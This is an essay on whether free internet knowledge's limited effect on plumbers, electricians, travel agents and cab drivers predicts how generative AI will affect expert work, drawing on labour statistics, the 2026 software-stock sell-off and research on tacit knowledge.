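# Free Knowledge and Skilled Trades: How Far the Internet Analogy Holds for AI-Enabled Work

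## The analogy and the argument it carries

The internet gave the public free access to much of what plumbers, electricians, mechanics and cooks know about their work, and the public kept hiring them. Many writers treat this as a precedent for generative AI, systems that produce text, code, images and other material on request. They reason that free answers and cheap code will not put software developers, lawyers or accountants out of business, just as free instructions did not put electricians out of business. They are replying to an older idea, the obsolescence claim, that nobody needs the people who practise a trade once anyone can get its knowledge for free.

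In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist David Autor (2024) illustrates the analogy by imagining that he wants to replace the fuse box in his 19th-century house with a modern circuit-breaker panel. He has never touched electrical pliers and owns no insulated gloves, but he has a free Saturday, a nearby hardware store and many how-to videos on YouTube. Partway through the job, he discovers that his fuse box is not quite like the one in the video. He now risks a shock or a fire whether he turns back or carries on.

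The same video might have been exactly right for an electrician, who would have practised the procedures for handling high-voltage circuits and have the judgment to solve problems when the job didn't go as shown. Autor concludes from this that tools often make expertise more valuable, because they extend what an expert can do. This is a stronger conclusion than the usual one, that expertise merely survives. He defines expertise as the knowledge or competence that a task requires, and argues that it earns a premium only when it is both necessary and scarce.

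The video carried codified knowledge, which people can write down and pass on as text, diagrams, video or rules. Most of what the amateur lacked was tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled performance but cannot fully put into words. Autor takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Execution is distinct from both kinds of knowledge. It means carrying a job through to a finished result, and even someone who knows all about wiring still has to do the work of wiring a house.

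Autor makes a large concession when he says that AI is "more than simply YouTube for white-collar professionals". The amateur in his example went wrong because he lacked judgment, which a video could not supply because it could not respond to his particular fuse box. Yet Autor describes AI in the same essay as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" and as capable of expert judgment. He keeps his conclusion by treating AI mainly as an adviser, useful to people who already have a foundation of training and hazardous to people who have none. This is partly an assumption about how people will choose to use the technology, as he admits when he calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

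### The claim that the analogy answers

Autor argues that free information increased inequality, though it once looked like a great leveller. He quotes Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, who told the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman in 2005 that a 14-year-old in Romania, Bangalore or Vietnam "has all the information, all the tools, all the software easily available". But information was an input to decision-making, so free information made the people who take decisions, mostly graduates, more productive and better paid. Computers meanwhile took over much of the clerical and production work in the middle of the wage ladder. On this account, experts did survive free information, but the labour market around them changed.

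Andreessen's remark concerned opportunity and is easy to dismiss as the optimism of its day. Susskind and Susskind (2018) give the obsolescence claim a much stronger form in *The Future of the Professions*. They argue that professions exist because no one can know everything. People turn to doctors, lawyers and accountants for what the Susskinds call practical expertise, which covers knowledge, wisdom, experience, skills and know-how. In a society that kept its knowledge in print, citizens and the state struck a "grand bargain" with the professions. Each profession received the right to provide certain services, often exclusively, and in return acted as gatekeeper to its expertise. An internet society has other ways of producing and sharing that expertise, so the case for gatekeepers weakens. The Susskinds add that the bargain was already serving people badly, since most cannot afford a first-rate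 professional, or sometimes any professional.

The fuse box example does not refute the Susskinds' argument, because they do not expect clients to learn the professional's job from a video and do it themselves. Their alternatives include nurses who diagnose with the help of software, patients who pool their experience online, and systems that generate expert answers with no human involvement. One of their examples is online tax preparation, which almost 48 million Americans were using when they wrote. The software contains enough of a tax adviser's knowledge to complete the return, so the client's ignorance of tax law hardly matters, though it would have stopped an amateur working from a manual.

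The Susskinds are also more cautious about jobs than the bare claim of obsolescence. In their view, professional work consists of many separate tasks, and technology changes those tasks without instantly abolishing whole jobs. In the medium run they expect redeployment, not mass unemployment. In the economic terms they use, a tool is a complement to a kind of labour if making the tool cheaper or better raises demand for that labour, and a substitute if it lowers demand. They expect to see both for some time, with substitution prevailing in the long run. Because they attach no date to the long run, their prediction is hard to test, and the fact that lawyers and doctors are still at work in 2026 is only weak evidence against it.

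### The dispute over software in 2026

The disagreement then reached the stock market. On 2 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a plug-in that let its Claude Cowork program review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements. Technology shares lost $285 billion in value within 24 hours in response, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026). INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* instead blames an article by the firm Citrini Research, and puts the loss at nearly $1 trillion in a matter of days. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that an index of large American software companies lost more than 26 per cent between late January and its low in April. Commentators named the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the business of renting out programs by subscription.

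The selling came from a fear that companies would stop renting software and have AI agents write it for them. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, uses tools and carries out many steps without a separate instruction for each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* sets out the reasoning: companies pay software vendors because buying is cheaper than building; large language models, the systems underneath today's chatbots and agents, make building dramatically cheaper; so most companies will build, and most vendors will go out of business. This is the obsolescence claim again, applied to the ability to make software instead of a trade's knowledge. The writer doubted it, arguing that products such as the personnel system Workday are more than software, but had just replaced one small paid product in the way the theory predicts.

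Defenders of the vendors used the analogy. INSEAD Knowledge wrote, "Everyone can buy a shovel. Not everyone shovels their own snow", and also argued that corporate customers pay to pass risk to somebody else. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) had made a similar case two years earlier: YouTube and TikTok did not eliminate professional film crews, and language models will not replace the engineering of serious software, though they may lower its price and so greatly increase demand for it. The economist Oliver Hart, whom Kahn interviewed, did not find it obvious whether AI would lead more customers to buy software or to build it. AI makes it cheaper for vendors to tailor their products, which favours buying, but vendors who lock in their customers' data give those customers a reason to build.

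Share prices have not settled the matter. By 6 October the index stood at its highest since November 2025, and analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 per cent in March to 20.6 per cent, according to Jose. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, had observed in August that the pessimists no longer predicted that vendors would go out of business, only that they would have weaker pricing power and thinner margins. He rejected that prediction too. Then shares of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, dropped 16 per cent in one week of November, and AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) put the loss at another vendor, ServiceNow, at almost 43 per cent since January. AI was not investors' only concern; MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) pointed to trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia.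 Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, argues that the thesis was premature and focused on the wrong software, and that personal productivity programs will be displaced before the big corporate systems.

A share price reflects what investors expect a vendor to earn, not the demand for developers. A company that builds its own software may hire developers to oversee the work, while a vendor may prosper with far fewer of them. The article with the shovel in it predicts that the software industry will emerge "leaner and stronger", and mentions that the payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in February and the software maker Atlassian cut a tenth in March.

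### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The internet made the knowledge of the trades free.
2. The trades survived.
3. They survived because their customers pay for something other than information.
4. AI does to expert work what the internet did to the trades.
5. So expert work will survive.

The opening premise, that the internet made trade knowledge free, is true of codified knowledge but doubtful for the rest. If much of what an electrician knows is tacit, the internet never made that part available, so the survival of electricians does not show what happens to a trade when all of its knowledge becomes available. Defenders of the analogy often explain the trades' survival by pointing to tacit knowledge, but they overlook that this makes the internet a weaker test than their argument needs.

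The claim that the trades survived depends on which trades one picks. The usual examples are plumbers and electricians, who work with their hands in buildings that differ from one another. London cab drivers fit the claim less well. They train for years to memorise the city's streets, and Autor himself writes that navigation apps have made that knowledge "economically superfluous". Establishing what happened across occupations generally requires employment records rather than a handful of familiar examples.

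The analogy's defenders give several answers to the question of what customers pay for, and some could hold even if others fail. In the fuse-box story, the customer pays for competence he lacks. In the shovel example, he pays to be spared the effort, since almost anyone can clear snow. A company that rents its payroll system may care most about having a vendor to hold responsible when something breaks. AI affects each of these differently. A machine that does the shovelling removes the effort, and with it the reason to hire a neighbour, but leaves the question of responsibility unchanged.

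The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. That premise is plausible for a chatbot that explains how to do a job, because the user still has to do it. An agent that takes the job and returns a finished result, as agents already do with some real paid work, is more like a cheap electrician than a video about wiring. Some writers accept this and defend the conclusion on other grounds. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes much knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses the middle layer and the outer two resist automation however capable the models become. The developer Aaron Brethorst, quoted by Belshaw in *Tacit knowlede and domain expertise in a world of LLMs*, says the remaining human contribution is the ability to tell whether a result is right. Neither argument needs the internet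 as a precedent, so both could hold even though AI does something to expert work that free information never did to the trades.

### What "survive" means

The conclusion that an occupation will survive is also ambiguous. In the weakest sense, an occupation survives if some people still earn a living at it, even if pay falls, there are fewer workers, and the jobs in which beginners learn disappear. Writers who use the analogy tend to support the weak claim, that people still hire plumbers, and then reassure readers about a stronger one, such as that software is still a good career.

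A job can survive while its pay falls, because pay depends on how scarce the required skills are. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, whose work is broadly similar in that both make quick decisions to prevent collisions. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, a gap he attributes to the years of training that only controllers need. If AI allowed many more people to do a controller's work, society would need controllers as much as ever but could pay them much less. Autor sees this "devaluation of expertise", rather than a future without jobs, as the real danger AI poses to workers.

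Employment can also move separately, and in either direction. When desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s, some predicted the end of commercial printers, since any office could now lay out and print its own documents. In Kahn's account, the number of American print shops instead rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, and employment in printing peaked at about 680,000 in 1998. But the new programs had taken over the work of typesetters, paste-up artists and colour-separation specialists, whose numbers declined throughout the decade, and competition among all those shops squeezed margins until the industry consolidated. A correct forecast in 1985 that printing would survive would therefore have misled typesetters who took it as reassurance about their own jobs. Software developers' employment has so far held up better than typesetters' did. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer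 jobs*, finds it at record levels after three years of AI use.

Total developer employment can reach a record while entry-level jobs shrink, if experienced developers with AI tools take over the simpler work that firms used to give to new graduates. Autor notes that professionals acquire their judgment through years of supervised practice. A firm that stops hiring beginners may therefore not miss them until its senior staff begin to retire.

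## What free information did to trades and other occupations

Free knowledge could put plumbers out of business in two ways. Customers could learn from videos to fix their own pipes, or newcomers could learn the trade cheaply and undercut established plumbers. American statistics bear on both possibilities. Surveys from before YouTube opened in 2005 until 2023 show how much of their home improvement homeowners did themselves, and the government tracks plumbers' numbers and pay.

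### Do-it-yourself work before and after online video

American homeowners spent $138.1 billion on home improvements in 2003, of which $37.1 billion, or 27 per cent, went on do-it-yourself (DIY) projects, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *The Changing Structure of the Home Remodeling Industry* (2005). Over the next twenty years the DIY share fell to 15.9 per cent, though it should have grown if free instruction had turned customers into their own tradesmen. In the table below, the figures for 2005 to 2019 come from the centre's *Improving America's Housing 2021* (2021) and the last two from its *Improving America's Housing 2025* (2025).

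| Year | DIY share of homeowners' improvement spending |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 27% |
| 2005 | 24% |
| 2009 | 21% |
| 2019 | 17% |
| 2021 | 20% |
| 2023 | 15.9% |

The fall in the DIY share of spending overstates the decline in DIY work, because a contractor's bill includes labour, materials, profit and overhead, while the DIY figure covers only materials, not the owners' labour. When contractors charge more, the DIY share drops even if owners do as much work as before. The proportion of projects involving DIY changed little. In 2003, 42 per cent of improvements had a DIY component, and in 2019 nearly four in ten were DIY projects.

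The dollar totals show the same pattern. DIY spending rose from $37.1 billion in 2003 to $64 billion in 2023, roughly in line with consumer prices. Spending on professional work rose from $101 billion to $340 billion, about doubling after inflation. So Americans seem to have kept doing about as much of their own work while buying far more from professionals.

The effect of the videos is still unclear, since DIY might have declined without them. The homeowner population was ageing, and owners over 55 spend only about 15 per cent of their improvement money on DIY. But the share also fell among owners under 35, from an average of 33 per cent between 1997 and 2007 to 24 per cent in 2019, so ageing cannot be the whole explanation. Spending also shifted towards replacing things like roofs, windows and heating systems, which owners seldom do themselves. These jobs made up about 40 per cent of spending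 before the recession of 2007–09 and about half afterwards. If how-to videos did lead homeowners to do more themselves, other changes outweighed the effect.

### Plumbers' and electricians' jobs and pay

The United States had 438,280 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters in 2001, earning $19.78 an hour, according to official figures reprinted in Plumbing & Mechanical's *National employment and wage data for 2001*. In May 2023 it had 436,160, earning an average of $32.62 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. Both counts leave out the self-employed.

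Plumbing survived, but its employment barely changed over the 22 years, while the number of employees in all occupations grew by about a sixth from the 129.7 million reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2000* (2001). Plumbers' hourly pay rose 65 per cent, slightly less than consumer prices. There was a housing boom and a severe slump between the two dates, so comparing them is a poor guide to the path the trade took.

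Employment in a trade can stay flat even when demand grows, if the trade cannot find recruits. According to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies, most remodelling firms reported shortages of subcontractors such as plumbers, electricians and carpenters between 2015 and 2023. But a lasting shortage should push up pay, and plumbers' pay barely kept pace with prices. Either the shortage was milder than the firms' complaints suggest, or the firms were unwilling to pay enough to end it.

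Pay supports the analogy better. The median plumber earned $62,970 in May 2024, against $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* profile. Electricians earned a median of $29.61 an hour in May 2023, two cents more than plumbers, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, which show 712,580 electricians on payrolls. Including the self-employed, electricians held 821,000 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau's *Electricians* projects 9 per cent growth by 2035, three times the rate for all occupations.

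The Bureau made that forecast partly because AI data centres need electricity and workers to connect them to the grid. That demand is good for electricians, but it doesn't show whether free knowledge threatens a trade. Past employment doesn't show this either, because the number of electricians depends largely on demand for wiring and could rise even if every homeowner had learned to replace a socket.

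### Why people still hire them

There is a good case that people hire plumbers and electricians for their skill. An apprentice in either trade trains for four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, so a newly qualified one has 8,000 to 10,000 hours of practice that no one gets from watching videos. But customers might also have reasons that don't depend on tacit knowledge. A customer might hire a plumber because she is at work all day, or because she doesn't want to buy a welding torch for a single joint. The work can also be nasty and is sometimes dangerous. Plumbers work in tight spaces and answer emergency calls at night, and electricians risk shocks, burns and falls. Most states also license both trades.

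Some of the figures are consistent with nearly all of these explanations. In 2019 owners' own work accounted for 29 per cent of spending on landscaping, 24 per cent on minor kitchen and bathroom remodelling, 16 per cent on home systems and 12 per cent on exterior replacements such as roofs. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies attributes the low figures to skill, as most homeowners do not know how to replace a roof or a heating system. But roofing is also more dangerous than landscaping, and a furnace is heavy and more likely to need a permit. Ranking the jobs by difficulty would give much the same order as ranking them by danger, equipment or regulation.

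The pandemic helps separate some of the reasons homeowners do work themselves or hire a professional. Between 2019 and 2021, DIY spending grew twice as fast as spending on professionals, and its share rose from 17 to about 20 per cent. YouTube already had plenty of plumbing videos in 2019, but during the pandemic many owners were at home all day, and some did not want a contractor in the house. As people returned to their old routines, DIY spending fell 13 per cent in real terms between 2021 and 2023, while professional spending rose 14 per cent. Homeowners would not have lost their skills in two years, so for many jobs they evidently knew enough already, and the choice depended on whether they had time or wanted to avoid visitors.

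This evidence concerns jobs that owners might plausibly either do themselves or hire someone to do, and these are mostly small. The typical DIY project cost $2,600 in 2023, while the average professional one cost $7,800. A surge in painting and shelving during a lockdown is weak evidence about whether the same people would rewire the house if they had a free month. The pandemic also led buyers to move to cheaper areas, where younger households, the keenest on DIY, could afford to own homes, and this may explain part of the surge.

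Wealth is a weaker clue to why people hire tradespeople, because richer homeowners spend a smaller share of their improvement money on DIY but more in total. In 2023 owners of the most valuable fifth of homes put 10 per cent of that money into DIY, compared with 27 per cent for owners of the least valuable fifth. Yet in 2003 homeowners with incomes above $120,000 spent an average of $800 a year on DIY, about 90 per cent more than other owners, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies. Rich owners kept doing their own projects and added larger ones, such as extra rooms, that hardly any amateur would attempt, so their lower DIY share does not show that people pay to escape the work once they can afford to.

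Licensing mainly restricts people who sell their work. Many American jurisdictions let people work on their own homes, so the law explains only part of why homeowners call a plumber. It matters much more for newcomers who have learned from videos and charge half as much. States and localities often require two to five years of experience and a passed exam before a plumber may work independently, and free instruction alone could not meet those requirements. Customers can also hold a licensed contractor responsible if the work goes wrong. National totals cannot show how much licensing protected the trades. Comparing places with strict and lax rules, before and after online video, would be a better test.

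So the survival of plumbers is poor evidence for any one account of what customers pay for. The pandemic figures make time a strong candidate for small jobs. Skill probably matters more for large ones, but its effect is hard to separate from those of tools, danger and law. This makes it hard to apply the lesson to office work, where customers need no special tools and seldom risk injury.

### Travel agents

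Travel agents sold little besides knowledge of flights and fares and access to the reservation systems used to book them. Travel websites gave the public both. At the turn of the century, the United States had well over 100,000 travel agents. In 2025 it had 61,500, even counting the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents*.

Travel agents were also hurt by commission cuts and the attacks of September 2001. Airlines began cutting the commissions they paid agents in the 1990s, and in 2002 the large American carriers stopped paying standard commissions on domestic tickets. The attacks frightened people off flying, but they cannot explain the lasting decline, because passenger numbers recovered within a few years and the agents' jobs did not come back. The effect of the commission cuts is harder to separate from that of the internet. Airlines could risk offending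 travel agents partly because they could now sell tickets on their own websites, so online booking was indirectly responsible for some of the damage from the cuts.

Travel agency has survived as an occupation. The median agent earned $50,160 in 2025, almost the median for all American workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects people to keep paying for advice about unusual destinations and for help when a trip goes wrong. It also expects online tools, including AI, to hold down demand, and forecasts a gain of only 100 jobs by 2035. Even if the trade has revived since the pandemic, the Bureau does not expect it to return to its old size.

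Comparing travel agents with plumbers suggests that an occupation shrinks when software completes its task and survives when software only gives instructions. A booking site issues the ticket, but someone who watches a plumbing video still has to fix the leak. The rule also fits typesetters, since desktop publishing programs set the type.

### London cab drivers

London's black-cab drivers are an exception to the rule. Like a how-to video, a navigation app gives instructions, turn by turn, that a person still has to carry out. Yet it removed most of the practical need for the Knowledge, the cab drivers' examination on London's streets. Since app-based car services arrived in 2012, the number of black-cab drivers has fallen considerably, while the number of licensed private-hire drivers, who do not have to pass the Knowledge, has grown.

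Taxi driving differs from plumbing because millions of people can drive a route that an app gives them, while few can solder well even after watching a video. Once navigation was free, a large number of newcomers could do the job. Passengers in London hired these cheaper drivers rather than driving themselves, which is the second of the dangers that free knowledge posed to the plumber.

Licensing gave the cab drivers some protection, but less than it gave plumbers. Only black cabs may pick up passengers who hail them in the street, while private-hire cars must be booked. This right was valuable when booking meant telephoning an office and waiting. The rule remained in place, but it was worth much less once passengers could book a car in seconds from the pavement. Because the app also completed a task, the booking itself, the London case does not isolate the effect of navigation. If London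 had required every private-hire driver to pass the Knowledge, the same maps might have done the black cabs little harm.

There are also exceptions in the other direction, since an occupation can survive software that completes one of its tasks if it has others to sell. Tax software completes the return, but accountants and tax advisers are still in business. Even travel agents remain, in smaller numbers, after three decades of booking software.

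A better rule would be that the effect on an occupation depends on how few people can or will do the work that remains once part of it is free. Plumbers still had plenty of work that most people could not or would not do. Cab drivers were left with ordinary driving, and travel agents mainly with advice and help when trips go wrong, which only some travellers want to pay for. This rule fits the cases better, though partly because it was devised after them. It also implies that free instructions threaten an occupation only if many people can follow them, whereas software that does the work removes that condition.

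### Broadband in Norway

Carefully chosen occupations can support almost any rule, but a study of a whole workforce is less open to this kind of selection. In the late 1990s, Norway's parliament decided to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price. Because funding was limited and the terrain difficult, the network reached different municipalities in different years. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used these differences in timing to measure how broadband affected workers and firms between 2001 and 2007.

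Their method compares each municipality with itself as coverage grew, after removing changes that affected the whole country in a given year. In simplified form, the equation for wages is:

log hourly wage = a × education + b × (education × broadband coverage) + municipality effect + year effect + other controls

The coefficient b measures how much better or worse workers at a given level of education fared as broadband coverage spread. It would be biased if broadband had gone first to places where graduates were already pulling ahead. Akerman and colleagues found that the timing of the rollout was not systematically related to earlier growth in wages or employment, or to the local mix of industries and skills. It was related to urbanisation until 2002, but the results changed little when they excluded the big cities or allowed each municipality its own trend.

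Going from no coverage to full coverage raised graduates' hourly wages by about 1.8 per cent and their employment rate by about 2 percentage points. Workers who had not finished secondary school lost about 1.1 per cent of their wages, with no clear change in employment. For workers with a secondary-school diploma but no degree, the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These effects are modest, but they come from a few years of a single technology.

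Firms gained more than any group of workers. A ten-percentage-point rise in broadband coverage increased output by about 0.4 per cent from the same labour and capital. Graduates became considerably more productive, but only about a fifth of that gain went into their pay, at least in the short run. Firms that already had many graduates and computers tended to adopt broadband fastest.

The results by type of task bear most directly on the analogy. Akerman and colleagues matched occupations to American ratings of how much abstract, routine and manual work each involves. Abstract work means solving problems, communicating and handling information, and manual work means physical tasks that do not follow a fixed routine. A ten-point increase in broadband coverage raised pay in jobs heavy in abstract tasks by 0.9 per cent relative to jobs light in them. It lowered pay in jobs heavy in routine tasks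 by 0.2 per cent relative to jobs light in those. The estimated effect for manual tasks was close to zero. Broadband therefore complemented abstract work and substituted for routine work.

If the result for manual work holds for plumbers and electricians, their survival needs no special explanation, because the internet left their work largely unaffected. But the manual category is broad and also includes drivers and others with little training. The study also ends in 2007, when online video was young, and it measures the effects of employers getting fast connections, which they used for far more than looking things up. It cannot show what happens when customers learn how to do a trade's work.

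The Norwegian evidence supports the analogy for expert office workers better than the plumber example does. Lawyers, engineers and managers worked with information, and workers of that general kind became more valuable when information became cheap and quick to obtain. They gained because somebody still had to interpret the information and decide what to do with it. That reason is weaker when an AI agent does some of the interpreting, so the evidence is less reassuring about agents than about search engines.

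### The choice of examples

People who use the analogy rarely mention travel agents. They naturally think of tradesmen they still hire rather than typesetters, so their examples come from occupations that survived and cannot show how often occupations survive free information. To learn that, one would have to start with a list of occupations from about 1995 and follow all of them, including those that have since shrunk too far to come to mind.

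The favourite examples of trades that survived also have other features in common. A plumber, for instance, does manual work on the customer's premises, in a trade that most states license. Any of these features might have protected plumbers, but software developers share almost none of them. Developers usually need no licence, and their work is text that can be sent over the internet, just like the free instructions. In those respects they are closer to travel agents, though their skill takes much longer to learn. Their skill also differs from driving in London, because millions of people could already drive when free help arrived.

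## Tacit knowledge and whether AI can acquire it

Free instructions did not put plumbers out of work, and the usual explanation is that their skill is tacit. Employment records could not show how much this mattered compared with time, tools and licensing, but sociologists and psychologists have studied people trying to learn from instructions, and their results support the idea that instructions alone often fail. Whether a machine can acquire the skill is a separate question, and the case that it cannot has become much weaker since programs began to learn from examples.

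### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A person can know all the rules of chess and the standard advice on strategy and still play badly. Ryle denied that a good player first consults rules and then applies them. People can consult rules well or badly, since they may pick one that does not suit the position. If acting well always required consulting a rule first, choosing that rule well would require another rule, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to act intelligently without first consulting a rule.

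This argument shows that rules cannot be the whole of a skill, but not that a skilled person is unable to describe what she does. Michael Polanyi was interested in that second problem. In his opening example, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. A witness can assemble a likeness from police drawings of noses and mouths, but only by matching each drawing against a memory she cannot put into words. Polanyi thought that skilled people rely on many details while attending to the whole, and that attending to the details can spoil the performance, as when a pianist falters because he starts to think about his fingers.

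Polanyi held that even explicit knowledge rests on tacit understanding, because someone has to know how to use it. He did not treat the two as separate. For instance, a pupil who learns the rules for solving equations must already know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and no teacher lists such things.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder cannot state, though someone else may be able to. According to Chuma and colleagues, the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi thought that people could make much tacit knowledge explicit through metaphors and models, whereas Tsoukas thought they could only display it. This disagreement matters for the future of the trades because tacit knowledge offers less protection if people could write it down but have not yet done so.

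### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It ran at ordinary air pressure, when no other gas laser worked above about half that pressure. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without an arc forming. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, managed this in 1968 by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis, and kept the device secret until 1970. The equipment was not elaborate. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

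By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Most of the British scientists had first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first journal article, in June, gave more detail, but not enough for anyone to build the laser. A considerable literature followed, and several laboratories tried to work from it. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with the help of unpublished reports.

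The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Their scientists visited or telephoned, and in four of the twelve links that Collins traced, someone worked at the other laboratory for a period. Visits often failed too and led to more visits. Two people described trying and failing to learn from a colleague who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

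One reason was that the successful builders did not know which features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins gave another example in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long and have too much inductance for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen and copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

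Some of the failures had a simpler cause, which was competition between the laboratories. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more, and one admitted to having told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles served mainly to claim priority. Collins therefore could not cleanly separate what the builders were unable to explain from what they chose to withhold. A later article did give scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to follow it. Its scientists began by telephoning the authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote, he did not know whether they would succeed.

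Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the study, and added the term after a referee told him it was his subject. He later described a slower case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), about a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western physicists first repeated the measurement in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

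The laser study is good evidence against the obsolescence claim as applied to free information. Trained physicists with well-equipped laboratories could not build a working laser from papers, whereas the claim supposes that an amateur can do skilled work from a video. But by then Canadian firms were selling finished TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own, so it no longer needed to know how to build one. Tacit knowledge protected the builders only from people who wanted to make their own lasers, not from someone who would deliver a working one.

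### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could state but have not, because they want to keep it secret, do not realise that someone else lacks it, or have not noticed that it matters. Knowledge about the capacitor's wire is an example, because Collins could explain the problem in a couple of sentences once he understood it.

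Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but no rider could work through the equations fast enough to use them. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks this understates the difficulty. A butcher's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous cut. Cheng argues, on philosophical grounds and without data, that no list of if-then rules could capture quantities that depend on one another continuously. He and Collins still agree that a machine might reproduce a bodily skill without anyone having described it.

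Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part in that society. According to Taber, who reviewed the book, Collins meant the knowledge behind actions that depend on reading a social context. Collins saw no prospect of machines matching people in this kind of knowledge in the foreseeable future.

Most trades use all of these. An electrician may know that a certain local builder hid junction boxes behind the skirting boards, which he could tell anyone who asked. He can also feel when a terminal screw is tight, and judge how bluntly to warn an anxious customer about her wiring. When defenders of the analogy say that an expert's skill cannot be written down, they are often talking about a mixture of these, much of which could be written down if somebody took the trouble.

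### Watching other people do it

Free video seems to overcome the limits of print because the viewer sees the whole performance, including details that the performer would never think to mention. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) tested whether watching helps in six experiments with 2,225 participants. In the darts experiment, 193 students came to the laboratory and first watched a video of an expert, according to the Association of American Universities. People who watched a performance more often became more confident that they could do it themselves, but they did no better when they threw darts, attempted the moonwalk or played an online game.

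Kardas and O'Brien also looked for the source of the false confidence. Repeated viewing taught people which steps to take, but not how the steps feel to perform. In the last experiment, participants watched a juggler and then held the pins themselves. Just holding the pins made them less sure that they had improved.

These results apply to people who only watch. Chicago Booth's press release *Easier seen than done* mentions faucet repair among the jobs that look easy on YouTube, but a homeowner fixing a tap normally stops the video after each step and tries it, so she gets some practice and soon finds out if she is failing. Americans also did no more of their own home improvement after YouTube than before, although false confidence should have tempted more of them to try. Perhaps most discovered their limits as soon as they started. The experiments do help explain why free videos produced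 so few rival plumbers, since a person can see every step of a job and still be unable to do it.

### From rules to examples

For most of the history of computing, there was a sound argument that tacit knowledge was also safe from machines. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has specified in full, so nobody can write one for a task that nobody can explain how to do. Autor's examples are telling a joke, making a persuasive argument and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. People learn these things by doing them, as a child learns to ride a bicycle without studying gyroscopic physics. Economists call the resulting limit on automation Polanyi's paradox.

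Builders of expert systems in the 1980s ran into the problem of tacit knowledge when they interviewed specialists and turned the answers into if-then rules for a computer to apply. Cheng argues that this worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method because the specialists could state only the most regular part of what they knew. They could not supply the rules that mattered most, although the computer could have followed any rule it was given.

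A learning system does not need those rules because its developers give it many examples, such as photographs labeled with names or the beginnings of sentences paired with the words that came next. The system guesses, and a training program measures how far the guess is from the right answer, then slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that produced the guess. After enough repetitions, the guesses become good. Nobody has explained how to tell that two photographs show the same person, and the finished system contains no readable account of it either.

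The argument that a skill cannot be automated because it cannot be written down depended on the assumption that a machine can do only what someone has told it how to do. That was roughly true of the programs Autor calls the tools of the computer era, but not of the systems that have replaced them in many tasks.

Cheng goes further, claiming that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that no set of readable rules could describe. If such rules existed, he reasons, the model would be equivalent to an expert system, and expert systems have proved weaker than language models. This does not quite follow, because the expert systems people built were limited by what their builders could find out, so their failure tells us little about the best possible set of rules. But the weaker claim that language models acquired these abilities without anyone writing the rules is enough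 here.

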